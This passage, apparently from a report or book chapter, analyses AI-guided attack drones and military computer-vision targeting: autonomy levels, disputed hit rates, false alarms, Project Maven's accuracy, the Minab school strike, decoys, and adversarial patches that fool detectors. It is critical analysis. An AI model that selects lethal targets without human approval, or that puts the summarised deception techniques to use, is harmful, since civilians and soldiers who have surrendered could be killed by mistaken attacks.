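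Between matches, the computer estimates the drone's position from speed and heading, and the error grows with distance. If the error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, a drone that crosses the roughly 60-kilometre band of jammers along Russia's border without a match will be 1.2 kilometres off course. One good match removes most of that error, but the drone may not get one over open water, or over fields that snow has covered since the satellite photographed them. Height can be a problem too. Skydio, an American maker of reconnaissance drones, told CSIS that its visual navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras couldn't pick out enough features from higher up. The company said it had since raised the limit to 300 metres.

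A drone can navigate by itself without choosing its own target. The Lyutyi is a Ukrainian long-range drone reportedly used in up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route by itself, but CSIS found that an operator mainly controls the final approach.

The two jobs become connected when the software also looks for its own targets. If a crew sends a drone to attack trucks around a fuel depot and the drone is 1.2 kilometres off course, it may search a village instead. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes an expert who gives this as a reason to keep operators involved. He says an error on a 200-kilometre flight could turn the drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

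### Three degrees of target choice

"AI-guided" can describe weapons that leave very different decisions to people. For human control, what matters most is what a person chose before the software took over:

- **Chosen object:** a person marks one particular truck, and the software continues towards it.
- **Chosen area:** a person sets an area and a class of object, such as trucks, and the software picks which one to attack.
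- **Open search:** the weapon looks for targets and picks one, and no person has chosen either the object or a limited area.

A person who chooses a specific object for the drone to hit has at least looked at it, but if they choose only an area, nobody has looked at the target, and the detector's false alarms can become attacks.

A chosen area can be so large that searching it is hardly different from open search. An officer who picks one square kilometre around an ammunition store, after scouts have watched it all morning, knows quite well what the drone will find there. If the area covers 1,000 square kilometres and includes several villages, the officer knows very little about what the drone will find, although a person "chose the area" in both cases.

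Most well-documented systems belong under "chosen object". One is the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The New York Times describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. The Bumblebee's pilot and his navigator checked the building against a map and locked on. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody knows whether it harmed any soldiers. The pilot also chooses the object with The Fourth Law's module, NORDA's module and the VGI-9, according to their makers and the reporters and researchers who saw some of them demonstrated.

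Russia's Lancet and Tyuvik drones also use onboard image guidance. The Lancet has a lock-on mode, although Western experts doubted in early 2024 that it could reliably recognise objects. The Tyuvik, a light attack drone, went into serial production in May 2025. Its developers say that an operator picks the target and the drone then strikes by itself.

Several companies want to automate more of the attack. The Fourth Law's founder told CSIS that pilots should eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map, so they would choose an area rather than a specific object. ZIR System, another Ukrainian firm, is developing drones that could find and attack targets within a set zone without any communications link. Its software already recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Recognising civilian vehicles could help a drone avoid civilians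 or attack them, depending on which classes someone puts on the target list.

Ukraine's Hornet drones may already work this way. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Brown is an outside analyst, and his description leaves open whether an operator with a working link approves each target before the dive.

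Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters programmed before launch had flown at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no communications link, and that "everything it sees will be killed". People who flew other drones over the area afterwards found that the attack had hit two soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, dates the attack to about two years earlier and calls his statements the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told the outlet in 2026 that weapons which navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot don't exist yet. They and Kokhanovskyy could all be right if the Bakhmut attack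 was a secret trial that nobody repeated.

### The V2U

The strongest candidate for open search is the V2U, a Russian attack drone in use on the Sumy front. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* says it can look up to 60 kilometres behind the front for objects that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. Long War Journal's early report, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), was more cautious, calling the drone a significant step "if these reports are true".

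CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* has since concluded that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and that civilian casualties have resulted. It relies on Ukrainian analysis of recovered V2Us, which had enough computing power to run recognition software but lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. This hardware is better evidence than marketing material, but the missing radio proves only that nobody was steering. A drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. The claim that the V2U picks its own targets therefore depends more on how it behaved in flight, for which CSIS cites battlefield observations.

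UNITED24 Media, describing the same intelligence findings, says that operators can also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone link with a Ukrainian SIM card. This contradicts the CSIS account, unless Russia has built more than one version of the drone, which is quite possible. Nearly all of this information comes from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage but also a reason to stress the danger. It is also unclear how tightly Russian crews limit the V2U's search area, so the drone may belong under "chosen area" instead.

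### How much terminal guidance raises the hit rate

The best-known figures come from the March 2025 CSIS paper, which reports that drones that steer themselves in the last part of their flight hit their targets around 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with around 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones. CSIS interviewed people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who "agreed that these figures are correct", but it did not count launches and hits. Some of these companies sell drones or guidance modules.

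The paper puts the gain at three to four times, a figure repeated in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. But the percentages work out to a gain of between 3.5 times (70 ÷ 20) and 8 times (80 ÷ 10). These gains are relative to the average pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so for them the gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

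It is also unclear which flights the 70 to 80 per cent covers. Say a unit launches 100 drones. Jamming, bad weather and faults bring down 40 before the pilot can lock on, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The unit could report a success rate of 75 per cent (45 ÷ 60) or 45 per cent (45 ÷ 100).

DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Schmidt's drones have reached an autonomous hit rate of over 70 per cent in Ukraine. The figure falls within the CSIS range, but it has the same problem unless someone publishes the number of launches.

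In June 2025, three months after the CSIS paper, Stepanenko found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested terminal guidance for almost two years called it "raw". He said that the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. The second claim is plausible, because at that distance a camera with a 90-degree view and 640 pixels across covers a strip 1,000 metres wide, so a 7-metre truck spans between 4 and 5 pixels. Zooming in puts more pixels on the truck, which probably explains much of the difference between his 500 metres and NORDA's 2,000.

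Stepanenko's finding is compatible with the CSIS estimate, because a device can work well and still be rare. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, CSIS could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher.

Use has clearly grown since then. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. In *Smart weapons* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Ukrainian units strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision, and that it wants such capabilities on every drone at the front. But the figure of 70 counts types of system, regardless of how widely each is used, and the ministry gives no hit rate.

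Soldiers' accounts are less favourable than the official figures. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. "Our training models are not good right now," he said. The head of the German company Lancelot Systems told the same outlet that his company's model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80 per cent certainty, but the percentages he showed on his screen were apparently confidence scores rather than test results.

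A captain in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade, the unit that attacked the warehouse, and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This may not contradict the CSIS figures. Terminal guidance could aim worse than a good pilot and still hit more often, because the pilot can't steer once a jammer has cut the link. If so, terminal guidance should have a large advantage where jamming is heavy and a small or even negative one where it is light. Nobody has published hit rates by amount of jamming, which would show whether this explanation is right.

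Interceptor drones have the highest reported success rates. UNITED24 Media puts them at up to 95 per cent with AI assistance. But their targets fly against open sky, so these rates are weak evidence of how well image guidance works against trucks under trees.

### Jamming, survival and the power to call off an attack

One reason Ukraine wants these weapons is Russian jamming. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 or 300 metres, and use more powerful ones to cover whole stretches of the front. A pilot who can't hand over control to the drone's onboard guidance loses the drone just before it reaches the target. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. CSIS reports that troops can learn to use automatic guidance in 30 minutes to a day, and a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that one operator could eventually direct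 strikes on several targets at once.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine must field AI drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that any country whose existence is threatened will use whatever means it can, and that this will always conflict with international law to some extent. Some of the people who build the weapons are uneasy. "I think we created the monster," said Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA. He continues because he believes Ukraine's survival requires it.

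Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let software choose the target. Both armies already have drones that a person can steer to the end despite jamming, because the video and commands travel through a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone trails behind it. Stepanenko writes that both sides turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025, while image guidance was still unreliable. However, the cable limits how far and where a drone can fly, and each drone still needs a pilot. The pressure to let software pick targets therefore comes mostly from long-range attacks and the shortage of people.

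The main objection is that nobody can stop a drone that has no link to its operator, even though there is a duty to call off a mistaken attack. Many humanitarian groups and engineers want a trained person to approve every target and, ideally, to be able to abort the strike. The Ukrainian ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. That was true at Borysivka, where two people chose the building, but neither could have stopped the attack if a civilian had walked out after the link failed.

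Defenders can reply that no one can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands where the gunner aimed it, whereas a guided drone follows its target. If the launcher drives off the road and into the yard of the clinic, the drone will hit the yard, while a shell would hit the empty verge. Ordinary FPV drones also endanger civilians, though, because one that loses its link can crash anywhere with its explosives on board.

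Engineers could program the drone to abort its attack when it loses contact, but then any jammer would defeat it and the module would be pointless. Locking on closer to the target is a more practical compromise. A pilot who locks on at 400 metres is outside the range of most portable jammers and gives up control for about 14 seconds instead of 72. This wouldn't work against jammers that cover a wide area, or where a hill blocks the signal before the drone gets that close.

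None of this helps when a drone without a link picks its own target in a chosen area. UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. A pilot can meet that requirement by verifying a truck before locking on to it, but not if the drone finds the truck after the video feed has cut out.

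## Errors, changed conditions and deliberate deception

A drone that selects its own target may select the wrong one, and so may an officer who relies on the boxes a detector draws around possible targets. Even when a detector does very well in tests, most of its detections in the field can be wrong, partly because the things an army most wants to find are rare.

### Why most alarms for a rare target are false

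Suppose 100,000 vehicles drive through a region in a week and 100 of them are launchers. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. (These numbers are illustrative.) It flags 90 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are right:

share of alarms that are right = launchers flagged ÷ all vehicles flagged = 90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 0.08

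In a test with 100 launchers and 100 ordinary trucks, the same detector would flag 90 launchers and one truck, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99 per cent precision. For even half of its alarms in the region to be correct, it could mistake at most about one in 1,100 ordinary vehicles for a launcher.

Staff can raise the share of correct alarms without changing the software by searching only where launchers are likely. If earlier intelligence narrows the search to 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, the detector flags 45 launchers and 9 or 10 others, so more than 80 per cent of its alarms are correct. Some American planners apply similar reasoning to a war at sea. The journalist Katrina Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that people have told her an algorithm that can only detect that something is there might be good enough in a declared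 area of ocean, because commercial ships would have had time to leave. This works if the ships have left, but the algorithm could still flag a fishing boat whose crew missed the warning.

The usual remedy for false alarms is a second sensor. For example, a radar whose detector has the same error rates as the camera's could check every vehicle the camera flags.

| Check | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
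|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Camera and radar, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Camera and radar, both fooled by 400 milk tankers | 81 | 406 | 17% |

If the camera's and radar's errors are independent, using both sensors produces far fewer false alarms and misses only nine more launchers. But if 400 of the camera's false alarms are milk tankers, the radar may also misclassify their long metal cylinders as launchers, which would eliminate most of the improvement.

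Sensors and detectors share errors for many reasons. Two detectors may have learned from the same mislabelled examples, and heavy fog degrades both daylight and thermal cameras. A second of video can produce thirty detections of the same milk tanker, one per frame, but these are hardly more evidence than a single detection. An analyst who sees only the cropped picture inside the detection box, and already knows what the software called it, isn't a fully independent check either.

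### When the pictures no longer match the training

These calculations assume constant error rates, but these rates change with the season, terrain, camera angle and equipment. Training fits a network to a particular set of images, and it may not work on different ones. An image taken from directly above a truck shows its roof but not its wheels. Snow changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. In Ukraine, both armies have welded metal cages over their tanks to stop drones, and the cages hide the turret outline that a detector may have learned.

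A detector's confidence score may not drop when a picture is unlike those it was trained on. The detector converts a raw number z into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z), which doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is. For example, a very simple network might add 3 for a long cylinder and 1 for a row of wheels, then subtract 2. A launcher would get z = 2 and a score of 0.88, and so would a milk tanker. A snow-covered log lying across a row of tyres might also get that score, even if the training set contained no snow.

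An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles became much less accurate when test conditions changed. Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed the test in 2021, in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at first, when it had to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle using one sensor. Testers then switched to another sensor, and the program had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

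The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them lowered the accuracy. Simpson's figure was rough, and Defense One reported no sample size. Military Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", which is an overstatement, because this was a test of an experimental program. But the gap between confidence and accuracy, 65 percentage points, is so large that the lesson probably holds despite these doubts. An officer who saw a confidence score of 0.90 would have had no warning that the accuracy was so low.

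Engineers can correct overconfident scores if they have fresh labelled pictures. A common method, temperature scaling, divides z by a constant to move scores towards 0.5. It could not have lowered the Air Force's score from 0.90 to 0.25, because a score of 0.90 corresponds to a z of about 2.2, which stays positive when divided by a positive constant, and a positive z always gives a score above 0.5. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested several corrections in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that scores which were reliable on familiar pictures became less reliable as conditions moved further from the training data. The most reliable method under these changes was averaging the answers of several separately trained networks.

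A model's accuracy depends on when and where the pictures were taken, even when nobody is hiding anything. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for changed conditions, includes satellite pictures of buildings and land in 62 categories, among them hospitals, educational institutions and military facilities. A network trained on pictures taken before 2013 correctly labelled about 60 per cent of new pictures from the same years, about 53 per cent of pictures from 2016 onwards, and only about 32 per cent of the later pictures from Africa. Models trained on far more images have since done better on this test. But an army fighting in a region it has rarely photographed should expect something like the African result at first.

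### Maven's accuracy figures

Special operators in Somalia found Project Maven's first algorithms useless and disconnected them, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book about the project. A contractor later helped the operators get some use out of the software, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

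When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's detectors were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks, as Bateman and Manson discuss. The US team bought more satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms and retrained them overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. The software then started to find things. By May the Americans were regularly passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, with 267 on the busiest day, Kraus writes. Retraining evidently helped, although the number of points shared doesn't show how many were correct. The tanks outside Kyiv were also good training material because they stood in a line on a road and were easy to recognise.

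The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises that report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data emphasised deserts, and the success rate fell in other environments. Military Times, citing Pentagon data from Bloomberg, reports that the rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

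These figures are now out of date, since developers have had two more years to retrain the models, and they were incomplete at the time. "Correctly identified" seems to mean recall, or perhaps the share of objects given the right label, and neither measure includes false alarms on empty ground. Readers can't tell from the summary whether analysts had more time than the software or saw exactly the same pictures. A person who is right 84 per cent of the time but can examine only a hundredth of the images may still find fewer targets than the software.

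Using software and analysts together could miss fewer objects than using either alone. If the software misses 40 per cent of objects and the analysts miss 16 per cent, and their misses are independent, together they miss about 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.16). But they probably tend to miss the same objects, for the same reasons that two sensors share false alarms.

Later official statements are more favourable and less precise. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, lists among Maven's successes improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures. The models may have overtaken the analysts' 84 per cent, or the claim may refer to easier objects, such as ships, or to tasks that tired people do badly. The Army had made a similar claim in October 2021, when Colonel Joe O'Callaghan reported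 that AI had improved accuracy in an exercise and cut some targeting work from as long as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Three years later, the reported figure for the software was still 60 per cent. The two reports may not conflict, because people using the software could have become more accurate while the detector remained mediocre.

The results are worse when the software runs on the weapon itself. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Maven's team adapted its algorithms to run on drones and fed them a huge amount of data on Chinese ships. In demonstrations, the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The effort then stalled, only partly because of problems with vision. Fitting the software to many different drones was hard, the algorithms arrived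 late, and some manufacturers preferred their own.

### What public benchmarks add

Pierson calls the technology mature, and public tests support this for some tasks. DOTA, a widely used collection of aerial and satellite pictures, includes objects such as ships, planes, harbours and storage tanks. The best detectors now reach an average precision of about 80 per cent on it when testers accept any box that overlaps the one a person drew by at least half. But DOTA divides road vehicles into only two classes, small and large, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a detector can tell a launcher from a milk tanker.

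Detectors do worse when objects are small and crowded together. VisDrone is a collection of pictures taken by drones, mostly over Chinese cities. The winner of its 2021 contest had an average precision of about 39 per cent, while detectors now reach about 57 per cent on ordinary photographs, measured on the same strict scale. Some of that difference reflects five years of progress, but much of it comes from people and cars that are only a few pixels across.

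Public thermal data is limited. HIT-UAV (Suo and colleagues, 2023) provides 2,898 thermal images taken from drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres, over places such as roads, car parks and playgrounds. A detector could score very well on this dataset without having been trained or tested on vehicles under insulating covers.

Radar gives the clearest example of a misleading score. For decades, the standard test was MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US armed forces collected in the 1990s. Networks identify more than 99 per cent of its vehicles correctly. But *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each part of the image contributed to the answer, and found that the networks relied partly on the ground around the vehicle. This helped them because the ground's texture differed between vehicle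 types in both the training and test images. A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), has more than 190,000 images of 40 kinds of vehicle, and includes tests in which the scene or the viewing angle changes between training and testing. These tests are a better guide to performance in war, although nobody was trying to hide the vehicles.

Software that finds ships at sea or planes parked on an airfield can fairly be called mature. The public evidence doesn't support that description for software that identifies particular vehicles in unfamiliar conditions, which targeting often requires. Classified systems may be better, but the Pentagon hasn't published the tests that would show this.

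### A correct label on the wrong target

Some mistakes would remain even if every label were right. For example, a detector could correctly label a school as a "building", and someone could then wrongly treat it as a military building.

The school in Minab is the gravest recent example. Its target record still listed it as part of the naval base, although a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone and that the school's own walls were decorated in blue and pink. Maven's map can outline schools and hospitals in blue as places not to strike, but it outlines a school only if a database lists the building as one.

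According to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry said that some people at Centcom trusted Maven to detect outdated intelligence or contradictions in the data. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. Both accounts could be true, since people using the software can come to feel that a record's age has been checked even if the software was not designed to check it.

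Free Press Journal, relaying a New York Times finding, says targeting staff used satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school. Pictures of that age would date from around 2019, but the same article says that commercial images from 2018 already showed the football field and brightly painted structures. Either the staff's pictures were older than reported, or they showed the school but nobody recognised it. Newer pictures would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

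Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time to finalise each one. Civilian protection units, which had lost staff to cuts, never reviewed the site. A better detector wouldn't have fixed either problem. Software that classifies buildings by function might have flagged the school, but the WILDS results suggest it would also raise many false alarms, particularly in places with few training images.

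A person's status can change much faster than a building's. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to the Ukrainian drone above him that he wanted to surrender, the Wall Street Journal reported. The crew stopped attacking, dropped him a note and guided him to Ukrainian lines. A detector would have correctly labelled him "infantry" both before and after he surrendered, but attacking him once he had clearly surrendered would have been unlawful. Developers could train a detector to recognise raised hands, but at 5 centimetres per pixel, an arm is only about 2 pixels wide. A badly wounded soldier, whom the law also protects, may be unable to raise his hands and could look like someone taking cover.

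People make context errors without any software. During the withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, a US drone strike killed 10 civilians. The crew had tracked a white car correctly for hours but mistook its water containers for explosives. Kraus reports that Maven played no part in the strike, and that a member of its team claimed the 10 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. This is possible. An Air Force investigation found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the crew fired, and a detector might have drawn a box around the child. But it would have labelled the car, the men and the containers just as the crew did. Maven's own detections were once wrong more than half the time, so another team member's argument that "the machine can't be worse than a human" can't be right as a general rule.

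### Nets, dummies and decoys

In war, the enemy also tries to fool the detector. Camouflage makes real targets harder to find, which lowers recall, and decoys add false targets, which lowers precision. Both are far older than computer vision, and the law of war permits them, but it forbids disguising a launcher as an ambulance.

Decoys can undo the benefit of a second sensor. In the earlier example of a region with 100 launchers, a camera and an independent radar together flagged 81 launchers and 10 other vehicles. If the enemy sets out 200 decoys that look like launchers to both sensors, the two detectors will also flag about 162 of them, and the share of correct alarms will fall from 89 per cent to 32 per cent. The enemy gains this advantage without hiding any launchers, and gains more if each decoy costs less than the missile that destroys it. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported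 that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles in Ukraine.

The US Army has unintentionally shown that dummies can fool its software. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and marines used satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The organisers needed something for the algorithm to find and counted the detection as a success, but in a war it would be a false alarm.

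A detector that has learned from only a narrow set of examples can be easy to deceive. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which engineers spent days teaching a robot to detect walking marines. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot unnoticed. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Any human guard would have noticed the pair under the box, who were giggling. The engineers could easily have added pictures of boxes and somersaults to the training data afterwards, but they could do this only for tricks they already knew about.

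### Patterns computed to mislead a detector

Unlike camouflage for human eyes, which imitates leaves or shadows, a pattern made to fool a neural network need not resemble any real object, because its makers compute it from the network's responses.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny pixel changes that would make the network misclassify them. People could not see the changes, but the network labelled altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich". Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the altered photographs.

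Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and each influences the raw score z with an average weight of 0.001. Changing every number by 0.02 in the direction that lowers z reduces it by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 3. If an object's z was 1, it would fall to −2, and the object's score would fall from 0.73 to 0.12. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly how imperceptible changes add up.

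An enemy usually can't alter the pixels inside somebody else's camera, so Brown, Mané and colleagues looked for a pattern that works in the physical world. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), they computed a colourful sticker that a person could print and put beside an object. A network identified a banana on a table with 97 per cent confidence, but when the sticker was placed next to the banana, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. The sticker was clearly visible. It worked at many positions, sizes and angles because the researchers had varied these while computing it.

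That network assigned one label to the whole picture, so a conspicuous sticker could outweigh everything else. A detector examines thousands of positions, so a sticker in one corner needn't affect the box around a truck in another. Patterns on or near the object can still interfere with detection, as Du, Chen and colleagues showed in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), one of the first real-world tests from above. They printed patterns, placed them on or around cars, and photographed the cars from overhead. The patterns substantially weakened the detector's response. But the researchers knew which detector they were trying to fool, and they identified light, weather, season and distance as obstacles to doing the same against satellites.

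A pattern works only if the camera is close enough to resolve it. A pattern 2 metres wide covers 40 pixels at 5 centimetres per pixel but fewer than 7 at 30 centimetres, where most of its detail blurs into a few patches of colour. The viewing angle also changes the pattern's shape. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and found that a detector still recognised most of them correctly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues responded in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) with a 3D-printed turtle, which a network classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints. A pattern can therefore work from various angles, at least at close range, in good light and when its designer has full knowledge of the network.

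An enemy trying to deceive a vision system will often not know how its network works. The best recent evidence on attacks under this condition comes from cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems without access to their inner workings. Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but most did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it, so an attack has to work continuously until the car passes the sign. A tracker that keeps following a truck after the detector loses it for a few frames would give similar protection.

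An army shouldn't count on its detectors staying secret. When an attack drone crashes without exploding, the enemy can recover its onboard software and may be able to extract the network and compute patterns that fool it. Ukraine doesn't let companies download its training frames, which protects the data but not the models on its drones.

For now, a cheap decoy is probably a greater threat than a computed pattern. A decoy can fool people as well as software, and its maker doesn't need to know which detector the other side uses. A bright pattern printed on a truck's roof may hide the truck from one detector but make it obvious to any analyst who sees the image, and the pattern may have no effect on a thermal camera. Computed patterns would matter more if no person looked at the image, as when a drone searches an area without a link to an operator.

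### Making detectors harder to fool

The most direct defence is to add correctly labelled pictures of vehicles under nets, damaged vehicles and known decoys to the training data. Where real pictures are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. Defense One reports that researchers increasingly do this for military targets because Russian and Chinese missiles are hard to photograph from every side. Artificial pictures can introduce new errors if their shadows or textures differ from those in real ones, so testers still need real pictures to check the result.

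Developers can also include computed patterns in the training data, a method called adversarial training. It makes a network more resistant to patterns similar to those it has seen, but it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures and does not guarantee protection against a new kind of attack. An army that rarely faces such patterns may decide that the added resistance is not worth the lost accuracy.

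Looking again with another sensor, at another time or from another angle is often more useful. A wooden launcher has no engine heat, leaves no fresh tracks and never drives to a reload point. A second picture from another angle can expose a flat panel or stop a computed pattern from fooling the software. The enemy can add heaters, radar reflectors and wheels, but each addition makes a decoy more expensive, so the enemy can afford fewer of them and they cause fewer false alarms.

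Software can also withhold a label when a picture differs too much from the training data. A separate program makes the comparison and marks such pictures "unfamiliar". If the Air Force's program had included this check, it might have flagged the near-vertical view. But the check also produces misses and false alarms, and in the first winter of a war it might mark almost everything as unfamiliar. Staff would then have to switch the check off or go back to scanning by hand.

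### Testing and accreditation

Finding out how well these defences work requires testing the detector in the conditions where it will operate. In August 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models for national security use (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it would evaluate "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (Defense Daily, *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*). On that description, the agency checks how developers built and tested a model, which is valuable but doesn't measure the model's error rate in a particular place and season.

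MeriTalk reports that by late 2025 the agency had accredited only two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence organisation. It had also written a standard model card, a document that records how a model was built and tested. In May 2026, it was inviting companies into a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accreditation could help a company win government contracts.

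Ninety days is quick for a government process but very slow compared with the overnight retraining in Ukraine. A retrained model has new errors as well as new strengths, so the old test results no longer describe it exactly. Troops would be stuck with a model that doesn't recognise snow if every update needed a full review, but if no update needed one, a change that improved recognition of tanks could make the model worse at recognising tractors without anyone noticing. Pierson proposes approving retraining and performance monitoring in advance, supported by shared facilities that test models across sensors with plenty of negative examples and unusual cases. This seems the right compromise, provided every update must pass a fixed set of tests before it reaches a unit.

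Those tests have to be large. If testers see no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that a detector mistakes fewer than one ordinary vehicle in 1,100 for a launcher, testers would need about 3,300 ordinary vehicles without a single false alarm. Repeating this for every combination of four seasons, five types of terrain and three camera angles would take about 200,000 vehicles. Pictures of launchers are harder to collect, and few armies have pictures of 100 different enemy launchers in the snow. Even with 100, if a detector finds 90 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 82 to 95 per cent.

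Testing therefore has to continue after a unit starts using the software. Staff can record which alarms were false, at least where a drone or patrol later gets a closer look. Measuring misses takes more work, because someone has to search a random sample of the frames in which the detector found nothing.

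## How the role of seeing in war has changed

Unless somebody samples the frames in which a detector found nothing, no person will look at them. Theorists wrote about pictures that nobody views decades before Project Maven, and scholars of war have since built on their ideas. Some of their claims are about what armies do and can be tested against evidence, while others are ways of describing war that may be useful or misleading but that no observation could refute.

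### Pictures without viewers

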